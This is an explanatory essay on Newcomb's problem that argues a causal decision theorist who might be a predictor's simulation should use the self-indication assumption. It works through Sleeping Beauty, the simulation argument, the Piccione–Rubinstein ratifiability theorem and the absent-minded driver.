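# Which anthropic principle a causal decision theorist needs to cooperate with a predictor

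## Newcomb's problem, causal choice and the two anthropic principles

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The agent picks between two options after a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and set the prizes accordingly. The two main theories of rational choice disagree about which option to pick. Causal decision theory, which prevails among philosophers who distinguish the two theories, leads the agent to the option that predictably earns less.

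One proposed solution keeps causal decision theory unchanged but supposes that the predictor might work by simulating the agent. A simulated agent could not tell that it was simulated, and its choice would determine what the predictor does. A causal reasoner therefore has to ask how likely it is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. Their competing rules are called anthropic principles because they concern what an observer may infer from being an observer.

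### The two boxes

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, presented a case devised by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent almost completely trusts a predictor's forecasts of the agent's choices. A transparent box holds $1,000 (K), and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 (M) or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

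| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. The predictor has already made its prediction and either filled the opaque box or left it empty, so nothing the agent does now can change which column of the table applies, and two-boxing pays K more in each column. If p is the agent's credence (degree of belief) that the opaque box is full, one-boxing has a causal expected value of pM and two-boxing has pM + K, so two-boxing is better by K whatever the value of p. In David Lewis's version of the theory, one of several described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the agent lists the hypotheses about how the things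 they care about depend causally on their act, works out what the act would yield under each, and weights the results by their credence in each hypothesis.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act is evidence about the prediction. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy. Conditional on one-boxing, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it expects a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected total of $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and with these prizes would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

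Defenders of two-boxing accept that one-boxers leave richer. They usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a good outcome under such rules doesn't show that the choice was good. Some also grant that a rational person who foresaw the problem would cultivate a disposition to one-box. On this view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is rational to acquire the disposition even though the act it later produces is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that the problem unfairly rewards irrationality. They argue that the predictor responds only to which act it expects, not to how the agent reaches it.

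Both camps can therefore talk about the plan an agent would like to have had. The best advance plan, or *ex ante* optimal policy, is the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem starts, counting everything that depends on the policy. In Newcomb's problem, that plan is to one-box.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) compute the value of a plan by conditioning on it, as an evidential reasoner would, and so count everything that depends on the policy. A causal reasoner who plans ahead may get a different result, depending on when it plans and how the predictor works. If the predictor will study the agent tomorrow, a binding promise today to take one box causes the million to appear, so a causal reasoner would make it. If the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, no promise the grown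 agent makes can affect the prediction, so a causal reasoner plans to take both boxes. Under the definition used here, one-boxing is the best advance plan in both cases.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason identically choose in separate rooms. Each receives M if both cooperate, K if both defect, M + K for defecting alone and nothing for cooperating alone. Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs, with the predictor in place of the twin, so one-boxing counts as cooperating and two-boxing as defecting.

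### Not knowing which agent one is

An agent that may be a simulation is unsure which agent it is, and this differs from being unsure what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses Lewis's example of two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Each knows every fact about their world, including what both gods do, yet neither knows which of the two he is. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about which of several indistinguishable agents one is, for example the real one or a simulation.

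The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) made widely known among philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

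Elga's answer is one third. Sleeping Beauty could be in any of three situations: H1 (heads, Monday), T1 (tails, Monday) or T2 (tails, Tuesday). If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should give T1 and T2 equal credence, because they feel exactly alike from the inside and belong to the same course of events. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give H1 and T1 equal credence. This is because the researchers need the result only to decide about Tuesday, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after the first waking. The fair coin toss would then still be ahead of her, and she should give heads one half. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and heads gets 1/3.

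The rival answer is one half. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking and should keep the credence she had. Elga agrees that she learns nothing that rules out a possible course of events, but thinks her credence should still shift, because her own position in time is now relevant to how the coin landed. The two sides also disagree about what Beauty should believe when she learns that it is Monday. If heads has 1/2 and the two tails wakings have 1/4 each, she must then raise heads to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Lewis, who defended one half in a reply to Elga, accepted this. Elga's side sees it as a mistake, because the coin is fair.

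### The two principles

Each answer is an instance of a general rule. For a possible world w, let P(w) be its ordinary prior probability, which ignores one's location in w. Let N(w) be the number of agents in w who have exactly one's own evidence. In Sleeping Beauty, each waking counts as a separate agent, so N is 1 under heads and 2 under tails.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule of weighting each possible situation by the expected number of agents in it who share one's evidence. For any one place s that the agent might occupy in world w:

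SIA credence in s = P(w) ÷ [sum over all worlds v of P(v) × N(v)]

For Beauty the denominator is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2. Each of the three wakings gets (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3, and so does heads. A world with more agents like oneself gets more total credence because it contains more positions one could occupy. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) illustrates the idea with a person called Alice, whose existence supports the hypotheses that made it more likely. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proposed the same formula in 1997 as a consistency condition on the beliefs of forgetful players, and Cooper and colleagues call it generalised thirding.

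The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule of keeping the prior over worlds and, within each world, reasoning as if one were a random draw from a reference class. The reference class is the set of agents from which one treats oneself as drawn. It must include everyone who shares one's evidence, but it may include others as well. Write R(w) for its size in world w. Then:

SSA credence in s = [P(w) ÷ R(w)] ÷ [sum over all worlds v of P(v) × N(v) ÷ R(v)]

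*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) defines the reference class as all the Beauties who wake in the experiment. R then equals N in both worlds, and the denominator is 1. The heads waking gets probability 1/2, and the Monday and Tuesday wakings in the tails world get 1/4 each. People use "halfing" to mean SSA with a class this narrow, containing only agents with one's own evidence.

A wider class gives a different answer. If the class also includes 98 people who are awake elsewhere and know that they are not in the experiment, it has 99 members under heads, one of whom has Beauty's evidence, and 100 under tails, two of whom do. A random draw is then nearly twice as likely to produce Beauty's evidence under tails as under heads, so her credence in heads falls to about 0.336. As more such people are added, her credence approaches one third. SSA is therefore a family of rules, with no definite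 consequence until someone fixes the class. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of SIA, nonetheless calls the question of what counts as an observer a plague on the whole field of anthropic reasoning.

SIA avoids this dependence on the reference class. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, treats SIA as an addition to SSA that first multiplies each world's prior by R(w), the number of class members it contains. SSA's sampling step then divides by R(w), so the factor cancels and the choice of class makes no difference, provided the class includes everyone who could have had one's evidence.

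### Causal choice in an uncertain place

An anthropic principle gives an agent credences, but the agent also needs a decision theory to make a choice, and the two have to be judged as a pair. Researchers on games of imperfect recall, in which players forget their earlier moves, already work this way. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study one solution concept that combines EDT with a form of halfing and another that builds on generalised thirding.

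A causal reasoner combines the parts as follows. It lists the places it might be, works out what each act would cause from each place, and weights the results by its credence of being there:

Causal value of an act = sum over places s of [credence in s] × [expected payoff if the agent acts that way at s]

In the second factor, the agent holds fixed what happens everywhere else. If it is the simulation, its act changes the prediction but not what the real agent does. If it is the real agent, its act changes what it receives but not the prediction. Unlike in evidential reasoning, the agent never supposes that a single act does both.

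The sum also needs an assumption about what the simulated agent wants. A simulation cannot spend the million, and the predictor may switch it off as soon as it has chosen. From here on, we assume that a simulated agent wants the real agent's payoff, just as the real agent does. Cooper and colleagues build this into their model by giving the agent a single utility function over final outcomes, whether it acts in the simulation or in reality. The assumption is substantial, because a simulation that cared only about its own experiences would have no reason to get a box filled for somebody else. We will flag every argument that drops it.

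Suppose a predictor always runs one simulation, and an agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated. One-boxing causes a gain of $1,000,000 if the agent is in the simulation and a loss of $1,000 if the agent is in the real room. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so the causal reasoner takes one box. Because the number of copies is certain, SIA and SSA both give these equal credences, provided the reference class contains only the two copies.

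The two principles give different credences once the number of simulations is uncertain. In a variant by Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it runs no simulation and fills the opaque box at random. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. Its forecasts are then right 75% of the time. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one position the agent could be in under heads and two under tails, so the credence of being the simulation is 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under halfing. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff under both, by about $332,667 under SIA and by $249,250 under halfing.

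When K rises to $400,000, however, the difference in credence changes the choice. At a credence of 1/3, one-boxing is still better, by about $66,667. At 1/4 it is worse by $50,000, so the causal reasoner takes both boxes. The best advance plan is still to one-box, for an expected $750,000 against $650,000. Two agents with the same decision theory, prizes and knowledge of the predictor thus choose differently because they use different anthropic principles.

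In these examples, what the act achieves at one place does not depend on what the agent would do at the other, but in other cases it does. If a predictor ran two simulations and filled the box only when both took one box, a simulated agent that expected the other to take both boxes would gain nothing by one-boxing. A causal reasoner therefore needs a view about what it does elsewhere before it can value an act here. Cooper and colleagues handle this with ratifiable policies, which an agent has no causal reason to leave if it expects to follow them everywhere else. A policy may involve chance, such as one-boxing with probability 0.9. It is ratifiable if every act it might produce has the highest causal value available, assuming the agent follows the policy at all other places.

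The idea of ratifiability predates its use with simulations. In an example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man knows that Death, a good forecaster of his movements, will look for him at midnight in either Damascus or Aleppo. If he settles on either city, he has reason to think Death will be there and that the other would be safer, so neither plan is ratifiable. Tossing a coin is ratifiable as long as Death cannot foresee how it lands, because neither city then looks better than the other. In other problems several policies are ratifiable, including some with poor outcomes, so a proof that the best advance plan is ratifiable does not show that a causal reasoner will follow it.

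## The argument that a causal reasoner should take one box because it may be simulated

The causal case for two-boxing assumes that the agent knows it is choosing after the predictor has set up the boxes. According to the simulation argument, the agent cannot know this. The argument has five steps:

1. A predictor can forecast a deliberate choice very reliably only by simulating the agent as it deliberates.
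2. The simulation has the same thoughts as the real agent and the same view of the boxes, so neither can tell which of the two it is.
3. The agent should therefore give some credence to being the simulation.
4. If it is the simulation, it chooses before the predictor fills the real box, and taking one box causes the million to be there.
5. Whichever of the two it is, it wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible.

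A causal reasoner that accepts all five steps should take one box, provided its credence in being the simulation is high enough.

The argument works without any choice affecting the past. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who found the argument independently, gives the order of events. The predictor scans the agent and runs a simulation of it, showing the simulation fake boxes and telling it that the prediction is already made. The simulation chooses, the predictor sets up the real boxes accordingly, and then the real agent chooses. A commenter compares this with everyday cases in which one person has to act without knowing whether another has already made a decision. The act can influence the decision only if the decision has not yet been made, and causal decision theory can weigh both possibilities.

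### Where the argument came from

Several people came up with the argument independently. The statistician Radford Neal recalls, in a footnote to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, that he wrote a paper on it some twenty years earlier and that the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Aaronson presented it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, as a way to take one box while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past.

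Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He says a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. To show why the predictor would need such a simulation, he imagines someone at the boxes whose mind wanders to a summer camp, a disliked counsellor and some hidden candy bars. The person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Nobody could predict that choice without access to the memory and the train of thought. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with the hardest problems of a class in complexity theory, because anyone who can reliably predict this one choice can predict everything else about you.

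A commenter objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes someone will take, which might involve just a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people could base the decision on any feeling or childhood memory they chose. He later said, more carefully, that the predictor must reproduce whatever the choice might be sensitive to, and that doing so creates another instance of the person, at least at the moment of choosing. He returned to the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), which describes the real and simulated person as two entities, separate in space and time but "tethered together" by common interests.

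Neal begins his 2006 version by asking how the predictor can be so accurate. He would find the case for taking both boxes convincing if the accuracy had an ordinary explanation. But any part of a person's memory can affect a choice, so he sees no plausible method except measuring the brain in detail and simulating it. On a functionalist view, which identifies a mind with what a system does rather than what it is made of, the simulation is a second conscious being.

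Neal also uses this argument to answer one of Nozick's. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into both boxes and would want the agent to take both, whatever they contain. Neal replies that the friend may not exist, since the predictor might simulate only the agent, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation will recommend one box. The second point holds only if the friend is also unsure whether the scene is real. A friend who knew it was real would still recommend both boxes, but the agent cannot be sure that it has such a friend.

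### How much credence is enough

Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that the predictor runs just one simulation and copies its choice. That makes it a pivotal simulation: its choice alone changes what the predictor does. One-boxing gains M if the agent is the simulation and costs K if it is real, so a causal reasoner takes one box when

s × M > (1 − s) × K, or equivalently s > K ÷ (M + K)

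With the standard prizes, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000 = 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. An agent that considers the two positions equally likely has s = 0.5, about 500 times the threshold, which is why one-boxing came out $499,500 ahead in the earlier example.

With a threshold this low, hardly any dispute about anthropic principles can matter. SIA and SSA both give s = 0.5 when the predictor is certain to run one simulation. If it runs one only with probability q, SIA gives s = q ÷ (1 + q) and halfing gives s = q ÷ 2. The table shows how large q must be for a causal reasoner to take one box under each rule, with M fixed at $1,000,000 and assuming that the agent's choice doesn't affect how a predictor that doesn't simulate sets up the boxes.

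| K | Credence s needed | Chance q needed under SIA | Chance q needed under halfing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $100,000 | 9.1% | 10% | 18.2% |
| $400,000 | 28.6% | 40% | 57.1% |
| $900,000 | 47.4% | 90% | 94.7% |

At the standard stakes, the two rules give different choices only if q is between about 0.1% and 0.2%. If the predictor is known to simulate, the agent would two-box only under a rule that made it more than 99.9% confident that it was real, although its evidence is the same whether it is real or simulated. So the choice of anthropic rule matters only when the two prizes are closer in size or when simulation is very unlikely.

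### What each act achieves when the predictor simulates

The most detailed treatment of the argument is by Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He concludes that causal decision theory is right in every version of Newcomb's problem once we specify how the predictor works, and that it recommends one box when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. His analysis rests on the payoffs to the real agent in four possible situations:

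| | You are real; simulation took one box | You are real; simulation took both | You are simulated; real agent takes one box | You are simulated; real agent takes both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better if you are real and one-boxing is better if you are simulated, so neither act is better in every case. The gain depends only on which agent you are, not on what the other one does. Neal assumes equal credences, so the causal advantage of one-boxing is again $499,500, whatever the predictor's accuracy R. For an evidential reasoner the advantage is $999,000 × R, because one-boxing is also evidence that the other agent one-boxes, and this evidence is stronger the more alike the two are.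 If R is close to 1, the evidential advantage is about twice the causal one, which Neal explains by pointing out that two agents each face the choice and each contributes $499,500 by one-boxing.

For a causal reasoner, then, the predictor's accuracy matters only as evidence of whether it simulates the agent. Neal assumes that the agent knows the predictor simulates it, and explicitly sets aside an agent that only suspects this. He can therefore assume equal credences, and his own anthropic rule, which updates on the fact that someone has exactly one's memories, plays no part in the calculation. The case he sets aside is the one where the anthropic rules give different answers.

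The 1/1001 threshold also depends on there being a single pivotal simulation. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and goes with the majority. The agent now has credence 3/4 of being simulated, but its choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. If every copy takes one box with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the causal gain from one-boxing is

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × M − (1/4) × K

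If the others are certain to take one box, the agent's gain from doing the same is negative, because no single simulation can change the majority. The gain is zero when each takes one box with probability p ≈ 0.99983, so the agent then has no reason to shift in either direction. This p also gives the highest expected payoff in advance, $1,000,000.08, which is eight cents more than always taking one box gives. The difference is trivial, but the example shows that a high credence of being simulated isn't enough by itself to justify always one-boxing.

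### Predictors that never simulate

The first premise is false for predictors of moderate accuracy. Neal describes one that anyone with enough money and few scruples could build today. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as education or height, and uses data on how often people in each category take one box. To get reliable data, the builder has to convince a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of proven accuracy.

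In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. Predicting the more common choice in each category would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If the predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9% of the larger one, it is right for 77% of each group. This is far above the 50.05% at which an evidential reasoner starts to take one box. But a participant who knew their category and how the predictor uses it could work out the chance that the box was full before choosing. Their choice would then give them no further evidence, so the example is a genuine Newcomb problem only if participants lack this knowledge.

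No copy of the agent exists in this case, so the simulation argument doesn't apply, and Neal thinks that two-boxing is correct. He tries to persuade one-boxers through a series of cases. In the first, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself does no harm. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, even though doing so is a sign of the lesion. In the second, the lesion affects how people make decisions instead of what they want. The third is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise fills none. Two-boxers in any given population then always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't object that two-boxers end up poorer. Neal thinks that the reasoning that supports smoking also supports two-boxing in the standard problem.

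An evidential reasoner can stop following the argument at the second case. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal discusses at length, thinks a lesion that works through people's decision rules is impossible. Ahmed and Neal also disagree about a case from John Pollock in which the predictor reads a gene. Suppose a test would tell the agent which variant it has. Whatever the result, the agent would then know the prediction and take both boxes. Pollock and Neal conclude that the agent should take both boxes without the test, and should certainly not pay $500 to be tested. Ahmed answers that the choice is evidence about the box only before the test, so it can be rational to choose differently before and after.

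A causal reasoner two-boxes in all these cases and therefore departs from the best advance plan whenever the predictor is accurate enough. So the simulation argument at most partly reconciles causal reasoning with that plan. Extending it to predictors that use genes or statistics would require a way of assigning credences that doesn't depend on an actual simulation.

Neal argues that a predictor could not achieve an accuracy of, say, 99.99% with statistics, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks while they are thinking. But a predictor may not need to simulate everyone. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that if the argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. It could then forecast one-boxing without a simulation, and the person would do better to take both boxes. Aaronson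 replied only with a joke.

This objection has force. Because people could base their choice on a childhood memory, a reliable predictor must be able to simulate those who do. But this doesn't show that it simulates people who choose by a simple rule, such as a causal reasoner who always follows the simulation argument. Neal himself notes that perfectly rational participants would all choose alike, which would make prediction trivial, and he rules out such populations when he defines the problem. An agent whose choice is easy to predict therefore needs some reason besides the predictor's record to think that it may be a simulation.

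At the standard stakes, however, even a weak reason to suspect simulation is enough. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor simulated it, one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, by about $8,900 under SIA and $4,000 under halfing. The agent should take both boxes only if it is at least 99.8% sure that the predictor used some other method. Someone well informed about how Neal's category predictor works could be that sure when facing it, but someone facing an unexplained predictor that has never been wrong probably could not.

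It is an open question whether anyone could simulate a human being well enough. Quantum physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state exactly, and Neal expects that even a very close simulation would sometimes choose differently from the original. An AI that runs on an ordinary digital computer would be easier to simulate, because a predictor could copy it exactly and run the copy faster in an identical artificial environment. Neal leaves open whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one, and whether an AI should choose as a human should.

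### Agents that know they are real

An agent that knew it was real would have s = 0 and would take both boxes, but it is hard to say how it could know. Pinching itself wouldn't help, as Aaronson says, because the simulation does the same and feels the same. An announcement that "you are the real one" wouldn't help either, because the predictor has to play the same announcement to the simulation to forecast what the agent will do after hearing it.

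Suppose instead that the simulation is slightly flawed, and that a careful agent can spot the flaws. The simulated agent then knows it is simulated and takes one box, while the real agent sees no flaws, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Neal notes that the predictor in this case would not be very accurate. So an agent that would act on the difference cannot both know that it is real and face a reliable simulating predictor.

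An agent could also reach the same certainty on more philosophical grounds, by denying that simulations are conscious. If it is sure that it is conscious itself, it could then infer that it is real. Neal accepts that on this view the predictor should count as one that uses categories, so the agent should take both boxes. But the unconscious simulation would go through the same steps, conclude that it was conscious and take both boxes, so the real agent would find the opaque box empty. This is no objection by causal standards, since the real agent's reasoning doesn't cause the simulation's, but agents who make this inference reliably end up with only $1,000.

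Stuart (2021) reports in *Outside the Box* that the physicist Patrick Hayden and his student Noah Shutty have suggested how a predictor might avoid creating a conscious copy of the agent. The predictor would use counterfactual quantum computation, which infers the result of a computation without running it, to learn what a simulation would have chosen. The agent could not then be a simulation, and the original conflict would return. This is a thought experiment, not a working method, but it shows that even a perfect forecast based on a full model of someone's brain need not involve a second observer. At the standard stakes, this possibility would change a causal reasoner's choice only if the agent were almost certain that the predictor worked this way.

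### A simulation with nothing to gain

The last objection is that a simulated agent may not want the real agent's payoff. Neal grants that if a simulation would care only about itself, the agent should decide as if it were real. A causal reasoner would then take both boxes, whatever its credence that it is simulated.

Defenders of the argument give different reasons for assuming that a simulated agent would care about the real agent's earnings. Aaronson stipulates that even a simulated agent aims to maximise them. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here, but adds that anyone designing such an agent would want it to care about its real counterpart. Neal doubts that a simulation could coherently be indifferent to the real agent, because their thoughts are almost identical and the simulation is never sure that it isn't the real agent. Since a person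 changes from minute to minute, he argues, someone who cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense would have no reason to care about their own future either.

Neal's last step seems to need more argument. Many people care specially about their own future because it will develop from their present experiences and memories, and the real agent's future doesn't develop from the simulation's experiences and memories. A selfish simulation may be unusual, but it doesn't seem incoherent.

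However, the argument works even if the simulated agent cares very little about the real one. Suppose a simulated agent values each dollar the real agent receives at a fraction c of what the real agent does. One-boxing is then better when s × c × M > (1 − s) × K. With s = 0.5 and the standard prizes, c only has to exceed 1/1000. Neither agent has to care about the other in a version Neal suggested in 2006, in which the agent had always intended to give the money to charity, because the real and the simulated agent then both want the charity to receive the million.

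## The case for the self-indication assumption

Only cases where K is fairly close to M and the predictor simulates some of the time, but not always, can show which anthropic principle a causal reasoner should use. In these cases, a causal reasoner that uses SIA takes one box exactly when one-boxing is the best plan to make in advance. This follows from a general theorem about forgetful players, which also shows when the reasoner's choice can differ from the best advance plan.

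### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues' predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent, and on heads it fills the box at random, so q = 1/2. Let M be $1,000 and K be $400, the same ratio as in the earlier example. Planning to one-box then yields an expected $750, compared with $650 for planning to two-box. At the boxes, a causal reasoner who accepts SIA expects one-boxing to gain 1/3 × $1,000 − 2/3 × $400 = $66.67.

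The amounts differ, but the two calculations can never disagree about which act is better. For any q and any prizes:

Advance gain from one-boxing = qM − K

Causal gain under SIA = [q ÷ (1 + q)] × M − [1 ÷ (1 + q)] × K = (qM − K) ÷ (1 + q)

The causal gain is the advance gain divided by 1 + q, the expected number of agents who face the choice. The real agent always faces it, and the simulation does with probability q. In the example, the causal gain is $100 ÷ 1.5 = $66.67. Both gains are positive exactly when K/M is below q.

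If the game is played for 200 rounds and the coin lands tails in 100 of them, real agents make 200 choices and simulated agents make 100. If they all take one box instead of two, the simulated agents' choices bring in $100,000 and the real agents' choices forgo $80,000, for a net gain of $20,000. Evaluating the advance plan means dividing this total by the number of rounds, which gives $100 per round, while using SIA means dividing the same total by the number of choices, which gives $66.67 per choice.

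This predictor is right with probability (1 + q)/2, so K/M < q exactly when its accuracy is above (1 + K/M)/2. With the standard prizes, this threshold is 50.05%, which is also where an evidential reasoner starts to take one box in the usual calculation. So when a predictor's accuracy comes entirely from occasional simulation, a causal reasoner with SIA and an ordinary evidential reasoner switch to one-boxing at the same accuracy.

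Only the SIA credence matches the best plan for all prizes. An agent with credence s of being the simulation takes one box when K/M is below s ÷ (1 − s). To match the best plan, s ÷ (1 − s) must equal q, so s must equal q ÷ (1 + q), which is the SIA value. A lower credence, such as halfing's 1/4, makes the agent take both boxes too often.

A higher credence in being simulated causes the opposite mistake. If K is $600, an agent that ignores the coin and treats being real and being simulated as equally likely expects one-boxing to gain 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $600 = $200. It therefore one-boxes, although a plan of one-boxing is worth $750 and a plan of two-boxing $850. Under SIA, the causal gain is −$66.67 and the agent correctly takes both boxes, so SIA isn't simply a bias towards cooperation.

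This argument assumes that the agent doesn't adjust its credences to suit the prizes. Cooper and colleagues make that part of their definition of a theory of self-locating beliefs, and an agent that did adjust them would not seem to be forming beliefs at all.

### The general theorem

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) studied a player who may face the same choice more than once without remembering the earlier occasions. A real agent and its simulation are formally one such player moving twice, because neither can tell which of the two it is, they share a payoff, and they follow the same policy.

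Piccione and Rubinstein wanted the player's beliefs to match long-run frequencies. If someone played the same problem repeatedly, their credence in being at a given point should equal the share of all their decisions that they make there. This rule is SIA. They then proved that, with these beliefs, the best advance plan is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner.

The proof compares a policy with a slightly altered version of itself. Suppose all the copies follow some policy. For each situation s, let f(s) be the expected number of times that a copy is in s, and let N be the sum of f(s) over all situations. Let G(s) be the change in expected payoff if an agent in s took some act A just once instead of following the policy, while everyone else kept to it.

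Now alter the policy so that at every choice there is a small probability ε of taking A instead. Usually nobody deviates. The chance that there is a single deviation and that it happens in s is about ε × f(s), and such a deviation changes the expected payoff by G(s). The chance of two or more deviations is of the order of ε², which becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. So, for small ε:

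Change in the policy's advance payoff ≈ ε × [sum over situations s of f(s) × G(s)]

SIA sets the credence in each situation to f(s) ÷ N. The causal gain from taking A is therefore the same sum divided by N, which gives:

Change in the policy's advance payoff ≈ ε × N × [causal gain from A under SIA]

Both ε and N are positive, so the two sides have the same sign. If a causal reasoner had a reason to switch to A, a policy that took A slightly more often would have a higher advance payoff, and the original policy would not be the best. So a causal reasoner never has a reason to leave the best policy.

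The proof requires credences proportional to how often agents are in each situation. A small change in policy affects situations in that same proportion, so the causal sum needs these weights to agree in direction with the change's overall effect. A rule that divides a world's probability among its agents gives too little weight to worlds with many agents.

The result also holds for an agent that sees different things at different points but remembers nothing from before. Piccione and Rubinstein proved it separately for each set of situations that the agent can't tell apart. The agent assigns credence only to the situations that fit what it currently sees.

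Cooper and colleagues report a sharper version by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who used the same proof to characterise every ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable under SIA if and only if the derivative of its advance payoff in the direction of each act is zero or negative, meaning that no small shift towards any act would begin to raise the payoff. This condition is weaker than being the best policy, because a policy can be better than every policy near it and still be worse than a distant one.

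We can check this with Neal's predictor, which runs three simulations and takes a majority vote. If every copy takes one box with probability p, the advance payoff rises with p at the rate 6p(1 − p)M − K. The causal gain from one-boxing that Neal computes is exactly a quarter of this rate, because there are four agents (the three simulations and the real one). This is why the p that leaves a causal reasoner indifferent also maximises the advance payoff. Neal adds that this policy is stable, because an agent considering a slightly higher p would have a reason to lower it, and one considering a slightly lower p would have a reason to raise it.

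Every finite problem of this kind has a best policy, so the theorem also guarantees at least one ratifiable policy. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the approach to games with several players and proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of the corresponding kind. This extension matters if the predictor is itself a player with something to win or lose.

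The link with derivatives also has a practical use. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases, but standard methods can look for a ratifiable policy by following the slope of the payoff uphill. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* on 61 problems, including some in which a tester may simulate an AI agent several times before deploying it. On one testing problem with about 540,000 decision points and outcomes, a commercial program searching for the best policy ran out of time with a policy worth 6.41, while every slope-following method reached 8.54 in about three minutes or less.

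### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrated their theory with a driver who sits in a bar planning the way home. To get home, which is worth 4, the driver must take the second exit off the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and on reaching one, the driver won't remember whether they have already passed the other.

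A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Tossing a coin at each exit does better, with an expected payoff of 1.25. In general, continuing with probability p at each exit gives

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3.

The driver reaches an exit, expecting to follow this plan. On every trip the driver reaches the first exit once and the second exit with probability 2/3. SIA therefore gives credence 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. Continuing from the first exit has an expected value of 2, because the driver will then leave at the second exit with probability 1/3 and go on to the motel with probability 2/3.

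| Where the driver is | SIA credence | Payoff from exiting now | Expected payoff from continuing now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First exit | 3/5 | 0 | 2 |
| Second exit | 2/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 1.6 | 1.6 |

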